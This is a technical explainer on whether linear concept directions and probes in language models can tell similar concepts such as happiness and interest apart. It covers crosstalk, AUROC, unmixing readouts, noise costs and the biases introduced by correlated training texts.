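# Can linear concept directions tell similar concepts apart?

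## Concept directions, readouts and cross-concept tests

Interpretability researchers, who study how language models process text internally, often represent a concept such as honesty, happiness or sentiment as a direction in a model's internal activity. They measure the concept by how far the activity extends in that direction. They use these measurements to monitor models for unsafe behaviour and to track the emotional tone of a conversation.

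The method has difficulty distinguishing similar concepts. Suppose a user and a model spend ten turns planning a trip to see a solar eclipse, and a probe for "happy" (a formula that turns the model's internal activity into one happiness score) gives a higher score each turn. The conversation may have grown happier, or, if the probe also responds to interest, it may have grown more absorbing while staying just as cheerful. Telling which happened requires knowing what the probe consists of and then running a test that involves both concepts.

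### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a fixed list for each token in the vocabulary. The model then applies a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the current lists of the token and those before it, and adds the result to the token's list. The residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The list after a given layer is the activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, so researchers can measure activations at 32 points. To get one activation for a whole text, they usually average over its tokens.

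A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, or equivalently a vector, the arrow from the origin to that point. Residual streams have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but the geometry is the same. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the layers' weights, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. We therefore have no particular reason to expect any single number to mean something by itself, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

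The search for concept directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this popular wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the hypothesis as a formula, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector of one concept that the activation encodes. The hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept, since language models represent the days of the week around a circle. It has plenty of support for some concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, but success with one concept in one model is poor evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a concept's direction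 is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. So "the happiness direction" is always short for a longer description, such as the direction that separated happy from sad stories at layer 20 of one particular model.

### From labelled texts to a readout

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each. Happiness in a text adds (1, 0) to the activation, interest adds (0.6, 0.8), and nothing else affects it. There are then four kinds of text, and the table's last two columns give their happiness scores under two readouts constructed in the next paragraphs.

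| Text contains | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Logistic-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| interest only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| happiness only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In a real model, the researcher doesn't know the two arrows and has only labeled activations. The difference-in-means method takes the average activation of the happy texts, here (1.3, 0.4), and subtracts the average of the other texts, here (0.3, 0.4). The result is (1, 0), the correct happiness direction. Interest cancels out because it is equally common in both sets.

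A concept direction depends on both the activations researchers average and what they subtract. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 concepts from stories about each concept and stories about its opposite. They treat the pair as the unit because the same concept can yield different directions when paired with different opposites. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions without opposites. For "happy", they took the average activation for happy stories and subtracted the average over stories for 171 emotion words. The resulting direction leaves out whatever emotions have in common, which a contrast with emotionless text would have kept.

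A concept's readout is the projection of the activation onto the concept's direction. To compute it, we scale the direction to length 1, multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the activation, and add up the products. For the text with both concepts, the happiness readout is 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6. Cosine similarity is the same sum for two directions, both scaled to length 1. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The happiness and interest directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so interest raises the happiness readout in the table by 0.6 even though the happiness direction is exactly right. This is crosstalk, a change in one concept's readout when only another concept has changed.

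A linear probe's weights come from training, usually by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the labelled examples. If a straight line can separate them, logistic regression converges to the line with the widest margin. For the four texts in the table, this gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to interest, so interest doesn't affect the score. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a similar two-dimensional picture to show that logistic regression can tilt away from a concept's own direction to avoid interference from another feature. Marks and Tegmark count this as a weakness because they were looking for the concept's direction itself. The tilt depends on the training texts. If none of them had contained interest, logistic regression would also have returned (1, 0), with the full crosstalk of 0.6 on any later text that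 did. Concept activation vectors, named in a 2018 paper by Been Kim and colleagues, are also directions found by training a linear classifier on examples of a concept.

The standard metric for a readout is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, both readouts score the two happy texts above the other two, so both have an AUROC of 1. If the interest-only text expressed twice as much interest, its difference-in-means score would be 1.2, above the happiness-only text's score of 1. One of the four positive–negative pairs would then be in the wrong order, and that readout's AUROC would fall to 0.75.

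In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and looks at what changes. Adding the difference-in-means direction, (1, 0), to the "neither" text produces exactly the activation of a happy one. Adding the logistic-regression direction produces (0.8, −0.6), which amounts to 1.25 units of happiness and minus 0.75 units of interest. Real models show a similar gap. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and found nearly equal AUROCs, 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for linear probes, but steering scores of 0.239 and 0.098, both low on a scale from 0 to 2. Scherbakov and colleagues reached between 1.18 and 1.27 on an adapted version of that scale with difference-in-means vectors from 1,000 stories per pole, though their prompts already concerned the theme of the concept, which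 presumably helps. The best vector for reading a concept need not be the best one for steering, and a steering result obtained with one is weak evidence about the other.

### Detection and discrimination

An AUROC for happiness measures detection, which is telling whether a concept is present. The eclipse conversation calls for discrimination, which is telling which of two concepts is present. A readout can detect a concept perfectly and still be unable to distinguish it from another. Suppose every happy text in the training data also expresses interest, and the remaining texts express neither. The difference in means is then (1.6, 0.8), and logistic regression finds the same direction. The AUROC is 1 on held-out texts of the same two kinds, but a new text with only happiness and one with only interest both score about 0.89. Testing on more data of the original kind can't reveal this problem,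 because no text in it has one concept without the other.

Harder negative examples help somewhat. Wu and colleagues included texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense, and the AUROCs above already reflect these texts. Such examples guard against confusing word senses, but it is less clear that they guard against confusing happiness with interest, since both can be present in the same sentence.

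Comparing different concepts' readouts on the same item tests discrimination directly. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned a direction for each of many categories and assigned each item to the category whose direction gave the largest projection. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was correct for 89% of cases about people, 72% about organisms and 52% about research topics. The errors tend to involve similar categories. For example, the procedure correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but then placed it among the fish.

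Raw scores can mislead when compared across concepts, because one direction may score high on many different inputs. Sofroniew and colleagues found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote twelve user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it, and the direction for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. But all twelve messages also activated the "loving" direction, including one about an eviction notice and one about a break-in. The researchers connect this with the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. Whatever the cause, a high "loving" score is hard to interpret without knowing how high that score usually is. To make scores comparable across concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues standardise each readout by subtracting its mean over a reference set and dividing by its standard deviation. In the eclipse conversation, a raw happiness score of 1.2 and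 a raw interest score of 0.9 do not by themselves show more happiness than interest.

### Three cross-concept tests

The simplest cross-concept test checks whether one concept's readout predicts another concept's labels, for example whether the happiness score separates interested texts from uninterested ones. The test has to hold happiness fixed, because the two concepts may occur together. If 80% of happy texts and 20% of the others are interested, with equal numbers of happy and other texts, even a perfect happiness readout with no crosstalk predicts interest with an AUROC of 0.80. One therefore computes the AUROC for interest separately among the happy texts and among the rest. In the toy model, the difference-in-means readout scores 1 in both groups and the logistic-regression readout scores 0.5 in both, although the two detect happiness equally well.

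*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes the same point in general form. Let T be the target concept and N a neighbour, each 0 or 1, and let α lie between 0 and 1. A score equal to T and a score equal to T + αN both have an AUROC of 1 for T, but only the second changes when N alone changes. The toy readout is the case α = 0.6. Klein also ran the test with edited restaurant reviews, using probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that scored the opinion of the service. Among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between the two service classes. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the probes' training data, so these figures describe a bad case, though not a very unusual one.

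If the AUROC for B stays near 0.5 within each group, or the edits don't change the score, the test found no relation between the two concepts. This is called a no-cross-effect result.

The causal counterpart is to steer A and measure B. For example, one adds the happiness direction and checks whether interest changes, either in its readout or in what the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, with task preference as B. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity (a rating like those of chess players), and then repeated the choices while adding an emotion direction on the words of half the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. If the scores had not changed, that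 would also have been a no-cross-effect result. When B is measured with a readout at the same layer, some of the change is just arithmetic, since adding (1, 0) in the toy model raises the interest projection by 0.6 before the model computes anything further.

The remaining test takes a measure of concept A from outside the readouts, such as the number a model gives when asked to rate its happiness from 0 to 9, and compares how strongly it relates to A's readout and to B's. The null result is no specificity, meaning the measure relates to A's readout no more strongly than to B's. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that happiness ratings in LLaMA 8B followed the interest probe (0.77 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe) far more closely than the happiness probe (0.10).

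A no-cross-effect result is evidence that A and B are separate, at least as far as the test could detect, whereas a no-specificity result is evidence that the measure fails to separate them. An article may report both as "no significant difference", for example when the AUROC for interest among happy texts is 0.51 or when a pair of links are 0.30 and 0.28. A reader who treats the two results as the same will draw the wrong conclusion from one of them. A happiness readout that was pure noise would produce both nulls, because it would not respond to interest and no rating would follow it more closely than any other readout. Neither null therefore counts as evidence for its conclusion until the happiness readout has been shown to respond to happiness.

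## How much overlap between two directions costs a readout

The four texts in the toy model differed only in happiness and interest, so logistic regression could remove the crosstalk without making the readout noisier. Activations in real models also vary with topic, style, length and other properties. This variation is noise in a happiness readout, and removing a neighbouring concept from the readout increases the noise relative to the signal. The size of the increase depends on how much the two directions overlap.

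Let u be the happiness direction and v the interest direction, both of length 1, with cosine similarity c. A text with x units of happiness and y units of interest has the activation

h = x·u + y·v + n,

where n is the noise. Assume for now that the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The examples below use σ = 0.3, where one unit of a concept is the difference between absent and present. Only the ratio of the two matters, since the raw scale of activations differs enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report an average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

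The AUROC depends on the gap between the two groups' average scores and on the noise in the scores. Suppose the positive texts score g higher on average than the negative ones, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation τ. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean g and standard deviation √2·τ. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(g/(√2·τ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For detecting happiness in texts without interest, g is 1 and τ is 0.3, so the AUROC is Φ(2.36), or 0.99.

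### Crosstalk

Projecting the activation onto u gives

h·u = x + c·y + n·u,

because u·u = 1 and v·u = c. The last term is noise with standard deviation σ. The middle term is the crosstalk: each unit of interest raises the happiness readout by c. More data doesn't help with this. Averaging the readout over 100 texts shrinks the noise from 0.3 to 0.03, but if all 100 texts contain a unit of interest, the average is still too high by c.

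The same formula predicts the result of the simplest cross-concept test. Among equally happy texts, the interested ones score c higher on average, so the AUROC for interest is Φ(c/(√2·σ)). The AUROC is 0.59 for c = 0.1, 0.88 for c = 0.5 and 0.98 for c = 0.9. Even the effect of a cosine of 0.1 is detectable in a large enough test.

Crosstalk can be useful when two concepts tend to occur together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions may be similar, making each easier to decode when the other is present. In the model above, a text with one unit of each concept scores 1 + c on the happiness readout, so if happiness never came without interest, overlap would make happy texts easier to detect. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that overlap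 between related features is partly meaningful structure, and cites a 1986 work by Hinton and colleagues in which overlapping representations make a network generalise. If this is right, we shouldn't expect similar concepts to have perpendicular directions in larger models just because more dimensions are available.

### Telling happiness from interest

If each text contains either one unit of happiness or one unit of interest, but not both, the average projection onto u is 1 for the happiness texts and c for the interest texts. The gap is 1 − c, so the AUROC is Φ((1 − c)/(√2·σ)).

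Projecting onto u − v separates happy texts from interested texts better. Happy texts score u·(u − v) = 1 − c on average and interested texts score v·(u − v) = c − 1, so the gap is 2 − 2c. The vector u − v has length √(2 − 2c), so the noise in the score has standard deviation σ·√(2 − 2c). The AUROC is Φ of the gap divided by √2 times this standard deviation, which simplifies to Φ(√(1 − c)/σ). When the noise is equal in every direction, no other readout does better at this task.

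| Cosine c | Happiness against neither, projection on u | Happiness against interest, projection on u | Happiness against interest, projection on u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Detection stays at 0.99 throughout because it doesn't involve v. At c = 0.5, the three average activations (neither concept, happiness, interest) form an equilateral triangle, so the best discrimination between happiness and interest is exactly as easy as detection. The happiness readout does much worse because it measures only the part of their separation that lies along u. At c = 0.9, the happiness and interest averages are 0.45 apart, but only 0.10 apart along u. With this amount of noise, the happiness readout's AUROC drops below 0.9 once c exceeds 0.46, while the AUROC of the projection onto u − v doesn't drop below 0.9 until c exceeds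 0.85.

An ordinary detection benchmark can hide most of this. Suppose half of the happy texts and half of the other texts contain interest. If each happy text is paired with each of the others, then in a quarter of the pairs only the text that isn't happy contains interest. At c = 0.9, the happiness readout ranks just 59% of those pairs correctly, but it ranks at least about 99% of the remaining pairs correctly, so the overall AUROC is still 0.89.

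On the projection onto u − v, a text with neither concept scores 0 on average, and so does a text with one unit of each. The projection can be used to identify which concept a text contains if we already know that it contains exactly one, but that is rarely the case in conversations like the one about the eclipse.

### Reading happiness while interest varies

For that conversation we want a readout w that gives 1 for a unit of happiness and 0 for a unit of interest, so w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. Many vectors satisfy both conditions. The noise in the score is σ times the length of w, so the best choice is the shortest one:

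wᵤ = (u − c·v)/(1 − c²).

Multiplying out gives wᵤ·u = (1 − c²)/(1 − c²) = 1 and wᵤ·v = (c − c)/(1 − c²) = 0. The squared length of u − c·v is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so the squared length of wᵤ is 1/(1 − c²). Separating the two concepts this way therefore gives 1/(1 − c²) times the noise variance of projecting on u, which is 1.33 times at c = 0.5 and 5.3 times at c = 0.9. At c = 0.9, a researcher who averages scores over independent texts would need 5.3 times as many texts to get back the original precision.

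The AUROC for happiness, regardless of how much interest is present, becomes Φ(√(1 − c²)/(√2·σ)), which is 0.98 at c = 0.5 and 0.85 at c = 0.9. In the toy model, with c = 0.6, the formula gives wᵤ = (1, −0.75), which is the logistic-regression direction (0.8, −0.6) multiplied by 1.25. Using wᵤ would raise the noise variance by a factor of 1.56.

Removing more neighbours multiplies the noise variance by a larger factor. If every pair in a set of concepts has the same positive cosine c, inverting the matrix of their cosines shows that this factor approaches 1/(1 − c) as the set grows. Removing even hundreds of neighbours therefore at most doubles the noise variance for c = 0.5 and multiplies it by at most 10 for c = 0.9. Real sets of concepts are less regular, and the factor can be much larger if a neighbour nearly equals a mixture of the target and the other neighbours.

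### Unequal noise

When activations vary far more in some directions than in others, cosine similarity alone doesn't determine how much overlap degrades a readout. The distance between two classes has to be measured relative to the noise. Let Δ be the difference between the classes' average activations and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, which gives its variance in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance s between the classes is the square root of ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. If the noise is equal in every direction, s is the ordinary distance divided by the noise's standard deviation σ. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove that if the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both classes, the best AUROC any classifier can reach, linear or nonlinear, is Φ(s/√2). The linear readout Σ⁻¹Δ achieves it.

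For the toy directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is always 0.6, but the best AUROC for telling happiness from interest depends on the noise in each coordinate. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3 in both coordinates, the best AUROC is 0.98. Raising the second coordinate's noise to 0.9 lowers it to 0.87, and the plain u − v readout reaches only 0.78. Raising the first coordinate's noise to 0.9 instead gives a best AUROC of 0.97. Dividing each coordinate by its noise standard deviation before computing the cosine gives 0.91 when the second coordinate is noisier and 0.24 when the first is. The unmixing factor 1/(1 − c²) still holds for unequal noise if c is this rescaled cosine and the comparison is with the best readout for happiness alone.

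Estimating Σ is the hard part, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the estimated matrix has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to every diagonal entry. With a very large λ, the readout becomes the ordinary difference in means. With a smaller λ, it adjusts more for the noise. Distances are also easy to overestimate. In one of Hai and Li's simulations, with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true difference between the classes, the obvious estimate of s was 3.24. Estimating Δ separately on two halves of the data and multiplying across the halves reduced this to 0.50.

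### A bound for neighbours that vary

Full unmixing is worthwhile only if the neighbour varies enough to do damage. Hai and Li, whose main concern is how much data a bias probe needs before a null result means anything, cover the range between no variation and unlimited variation. Their target is a demographic attribute such as gender, and the neighbour is another feature of the text that varies independently of it. Let ρ be the cosine between the two directions and η the neighbour's standard deviation divided by that of the noise. A readout along the target's own direction has an AUROC of

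Φ(s/√(2(1 + ρ²η²))),

because the neighbour adds ρ²η² to a noise variance of 1. The best readout has an AUROC of Φ(s*/√2), where s*² = s²·(1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²)). As η grows without limit, this approaches

Φ(s·√(1 − ρ²)/√2),

which is Hai and Li's orthogonality bound. Setting s = 1/σ and ρ = c turns it into the unmixing result above. The table shows how each readout approaches its limit in the happiness example when c is 0.9.

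| Standard deviation of interest | Projection on u | Best readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Trained probes can get close to the best readout. In simulated data, Hai and Li's probes stayed within 0.005 of the predicted AUROC for cosines from 0 to 0.9. Their evidence from language models is weaker. They resampled training sentences so that gender became increasingly correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a trait, then tested on balanced sentences. The AUROC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 at a correlation of 0.8. However, they resampled only once at each correlation level, and the AUROC at one intermediate level was higher than with no correlation. They also varied the correlation between labels rather than the angle between directions, so the experiment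 doesn't test the bound.

The overlap a readout can tolerate depends heavily on s, which is hard to infer from a detection AUROC near 1 because any s above 4 gives an AUROC above 0.997. For gender in the model Qwen2.5-7B, Hai and Li estimated s at 8.3 on templated sentences and at 2.8 after a language model paraphrased them. The detection AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984, but with a strongly varying neighbour at a cosine of 0.9, the bound would fall from 0.99 to 0.81. A researcher who has validated a readout only on clean, templated text may therefore be badly wrong about which neighbours it can handle.

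In all these results, overlap limits a readout built for one concept sooner than it limits what can be decoded from the activations. Suppose we require an AUROC of 0.95 for happiness, with σ = 0.3 and interest varying with a standard deviation of 1. Projecting on u meets this requirement only up to a cosine of 0.31, while the best readout meets it up to 0.75. A poor result from a single-concept readout at a cosine of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that the model fails to distinguish the two concepts. But fitting the best readout requires training texts in which the concepts vary separately, and the cosine is itself noisy because it is computed from estimated directions.

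### Representation vectors and readout vectors

In the formula for wᵤ, u is the vector that happiness adds to the activation, and wᵤ is the vector we multiply the activation by to measure happiness. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that features add up linearly in the activation and that a weighted sum can recover each feature. The crosstalk from concept j into the readout of concept i is the dot product of i's probe vector with j's representation vector. In a drawing by Garg and colleagues, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each feature can still be read without crosstalk from the other because its probe vector is perpendicular to the other's representation vector.

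For two concepts, the cosine between the readout vectors is the negative of the cosine between the representation vectors. The unmixing readout for interest is wᵥ = (v − c·u)/(1 − c²). The dot product of u − c·v and v − c·u is c − 2c + c³ = −c·(1 − c²), and both vectors have squared length 1 − c², so the cosine between the readouts is −c. In the toy model, the happiness and interest directions have a cosine of +0.6, while their readouts point along (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) and have a cosine of −0.6. Someone who compared two well-trained probes might therefore conclude that the model represents happiness and interest as partial opposites. Conversely, two probes with a cosine near 0 may respond strongly to each other's concepts if they were not trained to ignore them.

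A readout vector can also point well away from its own concept. The cosine between wᵤ and u is √(1 − c²), which is 0.44 at c = 0.9, an angle of 64 degrees. So we can't tell from a linear model's weights alone which part of its input produces the output, as *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out.

We can find what a readout reads by multiplying its vector by the covariance matrix of the activations. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes this method, which is due to Haufe and colleagues. If the four texts of the toy model are equally common, the covariance matrix has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). Multiplying it by the readout (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.2, 0), which points along the happiness direction. The method works here because happiness and interest are independent. If interest were more common in happy texts,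 the result would lean towards interest, just as a difference in means does. Sadeghi and Becker show that for the readout Σ⁻¹Δ the method returns exactly the direction of the difference in means, including any other concepts mixed into it.

The gap between the two kinds of vector appears in real models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared difference-in-means, a covariance-adjusted version of it and logistic regression in Llama-3.1-8B. The three methods gave geometrically distinct directions that all separated the classes cleanly. The plots show each method at a different layer, so the choice of method may not explain all of the difference between the directions. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is more controlled, because it varies only λ. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering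 was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for reading was.

### How similar the vectors can be

Small overlaps can add up when many concepts are active at once. If every cosine between two directions is at most μ and at most k concepts are active, each with a strength of up to 1, the total crosstalk into any projection is less than kμ. Fifty active concepts with cosines of 0.02 could add almost as much to a readout as the target concept. The number of dimensions needed to fit m directions with cosines below μ grows as log(m)/μ², so keeping kμ below a fixed error takes a number of dimensions proportional to k²·log(m). Garg and colleagues prove that other linear schemes can't do much better, even if the readout vectors are chosen separately from the representation vectors.

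This limit concerns k, the number of concepts active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that for a fixed k, the number of readable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The limit also covers the worst case, where all the crosstalk has the same sign. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* requires only that readouts succeed with high probability, and finds that a number of dimensions proportional to k is then enough. Crosstalk from unrelated concepts may well cancel enough for this result to apply. Crosstalk from neighbouring concepts is less likely to cancel, because their directions tend to overlap positively and they tend to occur in the same texts.

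One might expect accurate readouts to require nearly perpendicular representation vectors. Garg and colleagues' Proposition 9 shows that they don't. It says that for any fixed error ε and any δ between 0 and 1, a number of dimensions proportional to k²·log(m) is enough for an arrangement with these properties, up to terms that vanish as k grows:

- every readout is accurate to within ε whenever at most k concepts are active, each at a strength between −1 and 1;
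- any two representation vectors have a cosine above 1 − δ, and so do any two readout vectors;
- each concept's representation vector and readout vector have a cosine between −δ and δ.

The construction uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, eₘ, p and q. Concept i has the representation vector eᵢ + λp and the readout vector eᵢ + λq, where λ = √(1/δ − 1) (unrelated to Sadeghi and Becker's λ). For δ = 0.1, λ is 3. Any two representation vectors then share the large component 3p, so their cosine is about 9/10. But the readout vector of concept i contains no p, so its product with another concept's representation vector is about 0, and with its own it is about 1. If the concepts are emotions, p could be something they all have in common, which makes their directions look almost identical without making them hard to tell apart.

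The proposition assumes activations without noise, but this arrangement amplifies any noise that is present. If we rescale the representation vectors to length 1, the readout vectors need length 10 to keep the scores on the same scale, so the noise variance is 100 times that of a plain projection. Removing the component 3q from the readout vectors, where it only makes them resemble each other, lowers this factor to 10. That matches the limit of 1/(1 − c) for many neighbours with a cosine of c = 0.9.

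Proposition 11 limits such arrangements by limiting the vectors' lengths. Suppose all representation and readout vectors have length at most γ, where γ is at least 1, and every readout is accurate to within ε under the same conditions as before. Each concept's two vectors must then have a cosine of at least (1 − ε)/γ². Any two representation vectors, and likewise any two readout vectors, have a cosine of at most

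εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

The proof uses the requirement that a concept's readout vector have a dot product near 1 with that concept's representation vector and near 0 with every other one. If none of these vectors is long, a dot product near 1 means that the concept's readout and representation vectors point in similar directions. The other representation vectors are nearly perpendicular to the readout vector, so they can't be close to the concept's representation vector.

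As ε goes to 0, the upper limit becomes √(1 − 1/γ⁴). For γ = 1 this is 0, so different concepts must have perpendicular directions and each concept has a single direction for both purposes. The limit rises to 0.56 for γ = 1.1 and 0.90 for γ = 1.5. Solving c = √(1 − 1/γ⁴) for γ⁴ gives 1/(1 − c²), the factor by which unmixing two concepts multiplies the noise variance. In the two-concept case, limiting the vectors' lengths therefore limits how much noise unmixing can add to the readouts.

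The condition on both lengths is essential, because doubling every representation vector and halving every readout vector leaves the scores unchanged. Small errors also loosen the bound quickly. With γ = 1, it allows cosines up to 0.15 when ε = 0.01 and up to 0.55 when ε = 0.1. A cosine of 0.5 between two concept directions therefore doesn't rule out readouts accurate to within a tenth of a unit, even if no vector is longer than 1.

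## Measuring the similarity of two directions at one layer

The formulas for crosstalk and unmixing assume we know the cosine between two concept directions. In practice, we estimate the directions from a limited set of texts, so the cosine can reflect the texts as much as the model. Measuring it takes five steps: choosing an opposite for each concept, extracting the directions from matched texts, computing the cosine for every pair of concepts, estimating the sampling noise, and comparing the cosines with a baseline. The directions should be differences in means, because the cosine between two trained probes can have the opposite sign to the cosine between the concepts themselves.

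### The opposite pole

Suppose happiness adds p + h to the activation, interest adds p + i and calm adds p + k, where the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The shared vector p marks emotional text in general. If we subtract the average activation for neutral texts, the happiness and interest directions are p + h and p + i, and their cosine is 0.5. If we instead subtract the average for the three emotions, p cancels out and the cosine is −0.5. Both cosines are correct because they compare different pairs of directions. A happiness readout based on the neutral average gives a higher score to text that expresses interest than to neutral text. A happiness readout based on the three-emotion average gives text that expresses interest a lower score than the average emotional text.

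The minus sign comes from the subtraction. Directions measured from their own average sum to zero, so k such directions of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1). *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that three such vectors form angles near 120°, whereas independent random vectors would be near 90°. With 171 emotion words, as in Sofroniew and colleagues' work, the average is only about −0.006, but the composition of the set still matters. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that most emotions in such a set are negative, so a direction for calm largely follows the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and its meaning shifts when the set changes. Calm would then look similar to happiness largely because the rest of the set is mostly negative.

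Naming an opposite, such as anxious for calm, specifies what the concept is contrasted with, but it also adds the opposite's features to the direction. Two concepts can then have similar directions because their opposites are alike. The safest opposite is probably the kind of text that the readout must distinguish from the target. For the eclipse conversation, that would be an equally detailed but emotionally flat conversation about travel, rather than a story about grief.

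A poor choice of negative examples can leave no usable direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for medical features of skin lesions in an image network. The classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate with random images as the negative examples, and 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

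### Matched texts and correlated concepts

The two sets of texts for a concept should ideally differ only in that concept. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each pole, so that both stories have the same characters, genre and language. The prompt format should also be the same for every concept. When they gave the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats, the average cosine between a concept's directions from different formats ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and changing the format shifted many concepts' directions in the same few ways. Comparing a happiness direction from one format with an interest direction from another would mix this shift into the measured similarity.

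A matched setup doesn't hold neighbouring concepts fixed. For example, a story about a warm person is usually also about an empathetic one. This can make two estimated directions almost identical even when the model represents the concepts as perpendicular. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors for two concepts, each present in half of the texts, and suppose that the concepts agree (both present or both absent) in 90% of texts. Then b is present in 90% of the texts with a and 10% of the texts without it. The difference in means is therefore a + 0.8b for a and 0.8a + b for b. Their dot product is 1.6 and each has a squared length of 1.64, so their cosine is 0.98. The restaurant reviews in Klein's probe experiment also had 90% agreement.

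More generally, let φ be the share of texts with a that also have b, minus the share of texts without a that have b. For perpendicular concepts, the measured cosine is r = 2φ/(1 + φ²). For concepts with a true cosine of c and equal lengths, the measured cosine is (c + r)/(1 + c·r).

| Agreement in the texts | Measured cosine, true cosine 0 | Measured cosine, true cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
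| 55% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even 55% agreement, which would be hard to notice when reading the texts, produces a cosine of 0.20. A researcher can correct for this by labeling every text for both concepts, computing the difference in means for a separately among the texts with b and the texts without it, and averaging the two differences. In the example, both differences equal a, so b drops out. This method requires enough texts that have one concept without the other. At 90% agreement, only one text in ten qualifies, so the researcher may need to write stories about warm people who lack empathy.

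Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic pictures of coloured shapes to show how correlation between concepts affects the similarity of their CAVs in image networks. They trained one network on pictures in which colour, shape and texture varied independently, one on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes, and one on pictures in which red and triangle only ever occurred together. The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive association when the attributes varied independently, and a small one when only triangles were red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the cosine between their CAVs was close to that between repeated estimates of the same concept. Because the experiment changed the networks' own training pictures, we can't tell from it how much of the similarity arose in the network and how much in fitting the CAVs.

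They also found negative cosines between colours, and suggest that the network has learned that a red shape can't be blue or green. A simpler explanation is the same arithmetic as for the three emotions. If three equally common colours have perpendicular directions, contrasting each colour with the other two gives a cosine of −0.5, whether or not the network has learned that a shape can have only one colour. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that in photographs of faces, CAVs for "beard" and "mustache", which often occur together, tend to align, while those for "mustache" and "makeup" tend to oppose each other.

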